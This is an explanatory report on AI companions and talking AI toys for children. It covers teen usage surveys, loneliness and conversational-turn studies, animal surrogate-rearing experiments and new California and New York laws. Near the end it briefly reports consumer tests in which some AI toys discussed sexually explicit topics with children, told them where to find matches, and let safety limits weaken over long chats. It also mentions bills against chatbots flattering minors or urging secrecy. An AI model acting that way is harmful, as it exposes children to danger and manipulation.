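Older children are more likely to use an AI companion on a phone than inside a toy. In spring 2025, Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 American teenagers aged 13 to 17. Seventy-two percent had used an AI companion at least once, and 52 percent used one at least a few times a month. Among those who had used one, about a third had discussed something serious with it instead of with a person, and about a third found talking to it at least as satisfying as talking to friends. Four in five users still spent more time with friends than with AI companions.

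These figures depend on what counts as a companion. In a Pew Research Center survey of American teenagers in autumn 2025, 64 percent used AI chatbots and about three in ten used them every day, but only 9 percent used Character.AI, one of the best-known services built around invented characters. Teenagers also chat with general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and the same conversation can count as companion use in one survey but not in another. Use may have changed since then, because in November 2025 Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters.

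We can't tell from the survey whether teenagers who discussed something serious with a chatbot "instead of" a person would otherwise have talked to someone. Some might have told a parent, while others might have told nobody. For those who would have told nobody, the chatbot didn't replace a conversation, though it could still have given them bad advice.

### Do companions make children lonely?

If teenagers who use AI companions are lonelier than those who don't, the companion may be taking up time and effort that would have gone into friendships. Lonely teenagers may also be more likely to look for a companion, or something else, such as a move to a new school, could cause both the loneliness and the companion use. A survey done at a single point in time can't distinguish between these explanations.

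In a study published in 2024, Huang, Lai and colleagues surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice, which gives some idea of whether symptoms of anxiety and depression or dependence on AI came first. The adolescents' average age was about 13. Those with more symptoms in the first survey tended to be more dependent on AI in the second, but dependence on AI in the first survey did not predict more symptoms later. This supports the idea that unhappy adolescents turn to AI, and gives no sign that AI was making them unhappier. But the researchers asked about dependence on AI in general, not friendship with a chatbot, and they collected their data before today's companions were available. An effect on friendships could also take longer to appear, or occur only in the heaviest users.

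The best way to tell whether companions change people, or whether certain people are drawn to them, is to assign their use at random, and researchers have done this mainly with adults. In a trial published in 2025, Fang and colleagues had 981 adults use ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type or talk to it, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any subject. People who chose to use it more ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants decided how much to use it beyond the minimum, so, as in a survey, heavier use may not have caused these differences. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it couldn't establish whether using one at all made people more or less lonely.

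Other experiments suggest a short-term benefit. De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced adults' loneliness about as much as talking to another person. They also found that people who used one daily for a week felt less lonely after each session than before it. This brief relief doesn't show that an AI companion can replace friends, and a week is too short to find out whether it makes people more or less inclined to see them.

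Adults are a poor substitute for children in studies of AI companions, because an adult who spends a month talking to a chatbot already knows how to make a friend, disagree with one and make up afterwards. A 12-year-old is still learning these things, mostly from other 12-year-olds. The trials with adults measured how people felt and how much they socialised, not whether their social skills changed, so even if the results in adults were good, children who rely on companions could still miss out on practice. Harlow's surrogate-raised monkeys were calm beside their cloth mothers and grew up unable to deal with other monkeys, though they had been deprived of far more than a teenager who uses an AI companion.

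### Counting the conversations that go missing

Suskind (2025) warns in *The Hidden Danger Inside AI Toys for Kids* that AI companions could stunt children's developing brains. One way this could happen is if children who talk to a toy talk less to people. Researchers can count how much a child talks to people, which they can't do with friendship.

Researchers already measure children's conversations with adults using a small recorder that a child wears all day. Software identifies who is speaking and counts conversational turns, in which a child speaks and an adult answers within a few seconds, or vice versa. In a study published in 2018, Gilkerson and colleagues tested 146 of the children they had recorded about ten years earlier. The number of turns between 18 and 24 months accounted for 14 to 27 percent of the variation in the children's later scores for IQ, verbal comprehension and vocabulary,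 after allowing for their families' social and economic position.

Conversational turns may not have caused all of this difference. A toddler who learns to talk easily gets more replies, and talkative parents may pass on their verbal ability genetically as well as through conversation. Experiments make a causal effect more plausible. Ferjan Ramírez, Lytle and Kuhl randomly assigned some parents to coaching sessions that encouraged them to talk with their babies more, starting when the babies were six months old. Those families took more turns than the others, and the children knew more words at 18 months. The coaching also encouraged parents to use the exaggerated speech that babies like, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of taking turns.

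Evidence also links screen time to less family conversation. In a study published in 2024, Brushe and colleagues recorded 220 Australian families every six months until the children were three. At that age, each extra minute of screen time went with about one fewer conversational turn that day, or roughly 65 fewer per extra hour. But parents may turn on a screen because they are too busy to talk, so turning it off might not restore all those turns. We also can't assume the estimate applies to toys that converse, since a television doesn't.

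An AI toy could reduce family talk more or less than a television does, depending on what it replaces. If a child plays with it instead of watching cartoons, the family may lose no conversation, but if the child brings it to breakfast, it may answer questions that a parent would have answered. The toy can also interfere when a parent joins in, as when Gabbo mistook parents' voices for the child's.

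Machines can prompt family talk as well. Dangol and colleagues cite research on voice assistants in which parents rephrased a request when the device misunderstood their child. This produces some conversation, though mainly about operating the device. As of August 2026, Shah and Murphy-Reuter still listed AI's influence on children's relationships with parents, siblings and friends among the subjects that need research. Researchers could put AI toys in some homes and ordinary toys in others and count the conversational turns in each, as long as the software didn't count the toy's voice as an adult's.

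Even an accurate count of conversational turns would miss part of what Goodacre worries about. A child who tells a toy about being bullied instead of telling a parent might lose only a dozen of several hundred turns that day. In one of the Washington comic strips, a toy called a child a cry baby. The girl who completed the story confronted the toy in her ending and, when that didn't work, asked her sister for help. A recorder would not have counted the conversation with her sister, because it counts only exchanges with adults.

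## How far do the animal results apply to children who talk to AI?

Nobody has raised children with conversational AI and followed them into adulthood, so people who fear its effects argue from other cases. Roche, Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues (2025), in *Policy guardrails needed as babies around the world begin to interact*, point to Romania's orphanages. Grindal, in *With AI, children risk learning to be human from a machine*, begins with a chimpanzee that a couple raised beside their baby son. Harlow's monkeys and the pump-fed rats suggest a similar warning, which depends on five premises:

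1. Young animals that grew up with a machine in place of a caregiver had lasting social problems.
2. They had these problems because of what the machine failed to provide.
3. Children need the same things from their caregivers.
4. Conversational AI fails to provide them too.
5. Children who use it will get less of them from people.

If all five are true, we should expect children who talk to AI to develop social problems of the same kind.

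### Did the machines cause the harm?

The animals' problems were real, though they were much milder in motherless quail than in Harlow's monkeys. It is harder to blame the machines.

Monkeys with cloth surrogates developed fairly normally if they also spent time with other infants, and company was part of what helped machine-reared rats. Much of the harm therefore seems to have come from isolation. The isolated monkeys lacked company because the experimenters had removed the other monkeys, not because of the cloth mother.

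Children probably need many of the same things as young monkeys, but an adult can tell a child that a talking bear is a machine and discuss what it said, which nobody could do for a monkey with a cloth mother. Conversational AI also answers quickly and often sensibly, which the surrogates did not, but it still has no needs of its own, and on a phone it gives a child nothing to cling to.

The animal experiments can't test the claim that children who talk to AI will get less from people, because the experimenters removed the animals' caregivers before introducing the machine.

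### Children in Romanian orphanages

The closest human evidence on losing caregivers comes from Romania. Roche and colleagues recount that tens of thousands of young children there suffered social neglect in orphanages. In the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, researchers placed some of these children with foster families and compared their cognitive, social and emotional development with that of children who stayed in institutions. They assigned the children at random, so the foster group was not simply the healthiest or most appealing ones. Roche and colleagues conclude that children need social nurture as well as food, water and shelter.

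This supports applying the monkey results to children better than any likeness between the two species could. But the study compared foster children, who had a family, with children in institutions, who had very little of one. Neither group had a machine caregiver, so the study didn't test what happens when a child has both a family and a machine. A child who loses half an hour of conversation a day to an AI toy is still far more like the foster children than those in institutions, and the study wasn't designed to detect the effect of such a small loss.

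This comparison also can't show which part of family life helped, because foster parents offered touch, conversation, play, correction and a lasting bond all at once. An engineer who wanted to build a machine for neglected children couldn't learn from it which of these to provide first, or whether a machine would help at all.

### What each machine supplied

In this table, "timing" means responding when the learner acts, and "relevant content" means something worth learning or a reply that fits.

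| Machine | Touch | Movement | Timing | Relevant content | Shared attention | Needs of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloth surrogate | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Moving surrogate | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Quail robot | Yes, with heat | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Tape | No | No | Only if the learner can trigger it | Yes | No | No |
| Robot finch | Yes, in some designs | Yes | Yes, in some designs | Yes | It turns to the pupil, not to objects | No |
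| Video | No | On screen | Only in a live call or if triggered | Yes | Limited | No |
| AI toy | Yes | Seldom | Yes, with faults | Yes, with faults | Mostly in talk | No, though it can pretend |
| AI companion | No | On screen at most | Yes | Yes | Mostly in talk | No, though it can pretend |

The next table gives the main results for one example of each machine.

| Example | Normal or improved | Impaired or no better | Not measured |
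|---|---|---|---|
| Harlow's cloth surrogate | Comfort when frightened | Mating, mothering, social behaviour | Effect on an infant that kept its mother |
| Mason and Berkson's moving surrogate | Almost no habitual rocking | Self-clasping, sucking | Effect on an infant that kept its mother |
| De Margerie's quail robot | Faster detours at two weeks | No advantage by day 20 | Later mothering |
| Derégnaucourt's passive song playback | Part of the song learned | Accuracy of the copy | Courtship, raising chicks |
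| MANDABOT, the robot finch | Copying not clearly worse than from live tutors | No deficit detected | Courtship, raising chicks |
| Kuhl's Mandarin videos | Moderate attention | No learning of the test sounds | Effect on family conversation |
| Gabbo, the AI toy | No later outcome measured | No later outcome measured | Learning, friendships, family conversation |
| AI companions, tested on adults | Brief relief from loneliness | Heavier users lonelier, cause unclear | Children's social skills |

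Researchers followed the infant monkeys raised with cloth surrogates until they were old enough to have infants of their own. Machines that can hold a conversation come closest to offering a child what a human caregiver does, but we know the least about how children turn out after using them.

### Adding a machine to a family

A little arithmetic shows why replacement and addition can have opposite results. Suppose an hour with a machine benefits a child by an amount *m*, an hour with people benefits the child by *p*, and a share *d* of the machine's time would otherwise have been spent with people. If the rest of that time would have done the child neither good nor harm, the net effect of an hour with the machine is

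*m* − *d* × *p*.

If an hour with an AI toy benefits a child a quarter as much as an hour with people, the child gains overall as long as less than a quarter of the time with the toy would otherwise have been spent with people. A toy that mostly replaces cartoons could then help, while the same toy at the dinner table could do harm. In the experiments that replaced the caregiver completely, effectively all of the time with the machine replaced time with a caregiver. Nobody knows what the share is for AI toys, and time with a toy could be harmful in itself if the toy gives bad advice or responds dismissively to a child's sadness.

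The formula gives every hour with people equal value, which is probably wrong. Two hours a day with other infants helped Harlow's monkeys enormously, and another two might have added much less. If the first hours of company matter most, losing some attention would do more harm to a child who gets little of it than to one who gets plenty.

Some animals had live company as well as a machine, and they fared much better than the isolated ones. They include the infant monkeys that had both a companion and surrogates, and the wild Savannah sparrows that learned songs from loudspeakers. These animals are a better guide to a child with a family than the isolated monkeys are. But a talking toy might replace some of a child's time with other people, while a loudspeaker in a field doesn't keep a sparrow from other birds.

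The chimpanzee Grindal discusses is another case of addition, although he doesn't describe it that way. In the early 1930s, Winthrop and Luella Kellogg brought Gua, a seven-month-old female, into their home when their son Donald was ten months old. They gave both the same comforts, routines and rules. Gua learned to walk more upright and to understand some language. The Kelloggs ended the experiment after nine months, by which time Donald was behaving in some ways like a chimpanzee.

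Donald had attentive parents throughout, so his case suggests that a non-human companion can influence a child who hasn't lost a caregiver. But he was only one child, and Gua was a chimpanzee playmate about his size who spent the whole day with him and could climb, wrestle and make chimpanzee noises. A toddler has much less to copy from a plush toy that answers questions.

### Hours, ages and outcomes

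The amount of contact also differs. Harlow's infants could cling to a surrogate for most of the day. Grindal cites reports from American parents that preschoolers average more than two hours a day on screens of all kinds, and most children probably spend far less than that talking to AI. A small amount of contact may have a small effect of the same kind, or no effect at all. The animal experiments don't show which, because few of them compared different amounts of contact with a machine.

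The animals also met their machines at or soon after birth, while most of the children in studies of conversational AI were at least three. The animal results therefore apply best to babies, the age group researchers have studied least with conversational AI. Fairplay, which campaigns against marketing to children, reports that companies market AI toys even for infants. Roche and colleagues suspect that a baby might be unable to tell a good imitation of a person from a real person, whereas a nine-year-old can at least argue about whether a robot is alive.

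Finally, Harlow's group recorded whether grown monkeys could mate and raise infants, whereas most trials of conversational AI tested what children remembered minutes later. A child might pass that test and still be learning to avoid arguments with friends, so the good results from these trials are not evidence against the social harm that people fear.

### Can AI open the social gate?

Michigan Public's *The Trojan Teddy Bear* sets out Dana Suskind's case, which begins with Kuhl's social gating hypothesis, the idea that social interaction enables early language learning. Suskind thinks that AI, unlike earlier technologies, can have the same effect because it converses and responds to a child's questions and fears. That would make it a powerful teacher, but the child would also absorb whatever else a company wanted, and the company may care most about holding the child's attention, collecting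 data and making money.

She also fears that AI will crowd out people, much as fruit snacks can make real fruit taste less sweet. Her other analogy is to an early infant formula that the 19th-century chemist Justus von Liebig made to imitate human milk. A French physician tried it on four newborns, and all of them died within days.

Suskind's first claim fits preschoolers better than babies. Responsive software has taught four-year-olds about bees, but a responsive robot failed to teach 18-month-olds a new word. The formula story is a good reason to test a substitute before selling it, but not to rule one out permanently, since modern formula feeds many babies safely. Liebig's formula also replaced breast milk completely, so its failure has little bearing on giving a breastfed baby an occasional bottle.

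Hirsh-Pasek (2026), in *When AI Goes to the Nursery*, proposes judging "social companion" products separately from products that complement learning. The evidence supports this, because several trials have found that children learn from well-designed questions about a story or cartoon, while we know almost nothing about how a toy sold as a friend affects a child over a year. If researchers group the two together, good results from lessons may help to sell companions, or fears about companions may keep useful lessons out of classrooms.

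Teaching machines are hard to separate from companions because good ones are often sociable. Elinor, the cartoon character, taught science partly by talking with children as a friend might, and children may soon tell secrets to a toy designed for bedtime stories. It might be more practical to look at whether a product is designed to keep a relationship going. Elinor's conversation ended with the episode, whereas a companion is meant to remember the child and resume the conversation the next day.

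### Do children need friction?

Grindal argues that children learn to be friends through conflict. Most children under five assume that others see, think and feel as they do, and a few minutes of sharing toys with another toddler corrects this. A companion that never refuses, misunderstands or leaves doesn't teach the child this. Living with a flock seems to have taught young cowbirds to stand their ground.

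A child who has siblings or goes to nursery already experiences plenty of conflict, but an agreeable machine could make the child less willing to put up with it. Roche and colleagues ask whether a child used to a perfectly attentive AI friend would choose to leave it for a real one, or be ready for the less predictable two-year-olds in childcare. Researchers could answer this by watching what children do when both kinds of friend are available, but nobody seems to have done so with conversational AI.

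An engineer could make a toy sulk or refuse to share, but the toy's needs would be fake. The child might get useful social practice, or might just learn to manage a machine. Grindal wants AI companions for young children to be open about not being human, so designers would have to choose between that honesty and fake needs.

### Robot nannies

In 2021, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and her co-author Ronny Bogani were less worried, and thought robot nannies were unlikely to cause significant psychological harm and might steady some children, since a robot doesn't lose its temper and is always available. They wanted the law to treat robots much like other toys, holding makers responsible for faults and misleading descriptions, and parents responsible for leaving a child alone with a robot for too long.

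Their main concern was that some children would develop a lifelong preference for the predictable company of machines. They noted that this needn't be bad in itself, since some children prefer books or animals. They also expected companies to play down what their robots could do, to avoid being blamed for harm. Many AI toy makers have instead advertised their products as friends, which weakens the case for leaving most of the responsibility with parents.

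In *On the Possible Impact of Robotic Childcare on Children's Brain Development*, Evers and Farisco would judge a childcare robot by the type of care it gives, the context and how much it is used. They expect no obvious harm from a robot that sings lullabies or helps to keep the house safe. They worry more the closer a robot comes to replacing human caregivers completely, because infants need skin contact, smell, eye contact and a caregiver whose facial expressions reflect real feelings. A child used mainly to robots might find strong human emotions frightening and withdraw.

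They also reject the assumption that human care is always better. A tired parent sometimes fakes cheerfulness too, and a neutral robot would be better than a violent adult. Harlow's infant monkeys took comfort from an object with no feelings, and it is unclear whether real feeling matters to a child who can't tell it is missing.

The answer depends partly on what the robot replaces, which varies by country. In Sweden, 86 percent of children aged one to five attended nurseries in 2022, so a robot at home in the evening might take up much of the time they have left with their parents. In Italy, only about a third of children under three attend a nursery, and a robot could free mothers to work or study. Evers and Farisco warn that governments might also see robots as a cheap substitute for nurseries, even good ones. Children would then lose the company of other children and the care of nursery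 staff.

### Children who get little adult attention

The most hopeful argument is that AI could help children whose parents work long hours or seldom talk with them. If nobody reads to a child at bedtime, a machine that does can't replace anyone. The smart speaker's questions improved story comprehension, so even an imperfect substitute might help a child who would otherwise have nobody to talk to.

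The evidence so far is less encouraging than the logic. The reading chatbot in Beijing helped comprehension less among children with weaker language skills. Neglected children also have the least time with people to lose, and a toy that keeps a child quietly occupied may give a busy parent less reason to talk. Suskind worries that a childhood with plenty of human attention could become a luxury, with poorer families relying on cheaper AI. A trial in such families would have to measure how much parents talked to their children as well as how much the children learned.

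### Advice to families and new laws

Much of the advice to families is precautionary. Fairplay warns against buying AI toys, with the support of 78 organisations and 80 experts, and Brookings gave similar advice in November 2026. Suskind wants to keep AI away from children, especially in their first years. No trial has shown that AI harms babies, but they lose little by avoiding it, because babies have learned little from machines. Better evidence supports having an adult join in, since toddlers learn more from a screen when someone beside them responds to it or explains it.

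California and New York have gone further than advising parents. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) and *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* (Hughes, 2026) describe most of the new rules. *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State* (Flack Broadcasting) covers an earlier law.

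| Rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| New York: AI companions must respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and regularly remind users that they are talking to AI | In force since 5 November 2025 |
| California: no toys with companion chatbots for children under 16 | Signed 10 September 2026; expires 1 January 2031 |
| California: time limits for minors, safety plans and alerts to parents about threats of self-harm | Signed 10 September 2026 |
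| New York: no "unsafe" chatbot features for minors | Signed in October 2026 |
| New York: no chatbot toys for children aged 12 and under | Signed 24 November 2026; takes effect 22 February 2027 for five years |

Rules about dangerous content have the best supporting evidence. Hughes cites tests by the U.S. Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organisation, in which some toys discussed sexually explicit topics or told children where to look for matches. The toys' safety limits also weakened the longer a child talked to them. The California State Senate's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk* gives similar reasons for the state's ban.

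Reminders that a chatbot isn't human may do less than lawmakers hope. A reminder can correct a false belief, but the children at the University of Washington already knew their toys were products, and many still judged them much as they would a person.

New York's law on chatbot features covers more than reminders. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), an amended version of the bill, would stop chatbots from flattering minors, encouraging them to keep secrets or telling them that the chatbot feels human emotions. It would also restrict the use of personal information that a minor had shared more than 12 hours earlier. If the signed law kept these clauses, a toy that pretended to be hurt when a child insulted it would probably be illegal, even if the pretence taught the child manners. Robovie's complaints may have won children's sympathy by making it seem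 hurt, but nobody tested the robot without the complaints.

Time limits directly address the concern that talking to a chatbot displaces time with people. The evidence for such limits comes mainly from studies that link screen use with less family conversation, and nobody has established how many minutes with a chatbot are too many.

The toy bans rest on both evidence and precaution. Unsafe content could justify withdrawing a particular toy until the company fixed it. The best reason to also ban toys without such faults is uncertainty about how a talking companion affects a young child. Roche and colleagues point out that today's babies will have passed through several sensitive periods before the first studies of babies and AI are finished. If a ban turns out to be unnecessary, most children will have lost little by going without the toy.

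Critics reply that bans also keep out useful products. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* objects that an earlier draft of the bill could cover tutoring tools, and that a temporary ban only postpones the problem. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Business groups said New York's law on chatbot features would effectively shut minors out of essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

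California's final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), meets some of these objections. It covers only physical products for play, and only if the chatbot inside can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. It exempts a stand-alone smart speaker that does neither. These limits come close to Hirsh-Pasek's distinction between companions and learning products. GeekRadar's *New York’s chatbot toy ban starts in February* (2026) explains that New York's ban also doesn't necessarily cover a bear that plays recorded lines. But neither toy ban applies to a companion on a phone, where most teenagers would find one.

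National rules were less settled. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* that the House passed its online safety bills for children by 267 votes to 117 in June. A Senate committee then advanced rival proposals that also cover AI chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

A temporary ban makes most sense if researchers use the time to find out what the toys do. LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S09408* (2026) describes an early version of New York's toy ban that would have required state agencies to study, within four years, the toys' educational value, their risks to development and how well parental controls work. The amended version that the governor signed doesn't require this study. It also bans anyone from distributing chatbot toys in the state, with no exception for research,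 so scientists who wanted to give the toys to some families and compare them with others might have to run the study outside New York.
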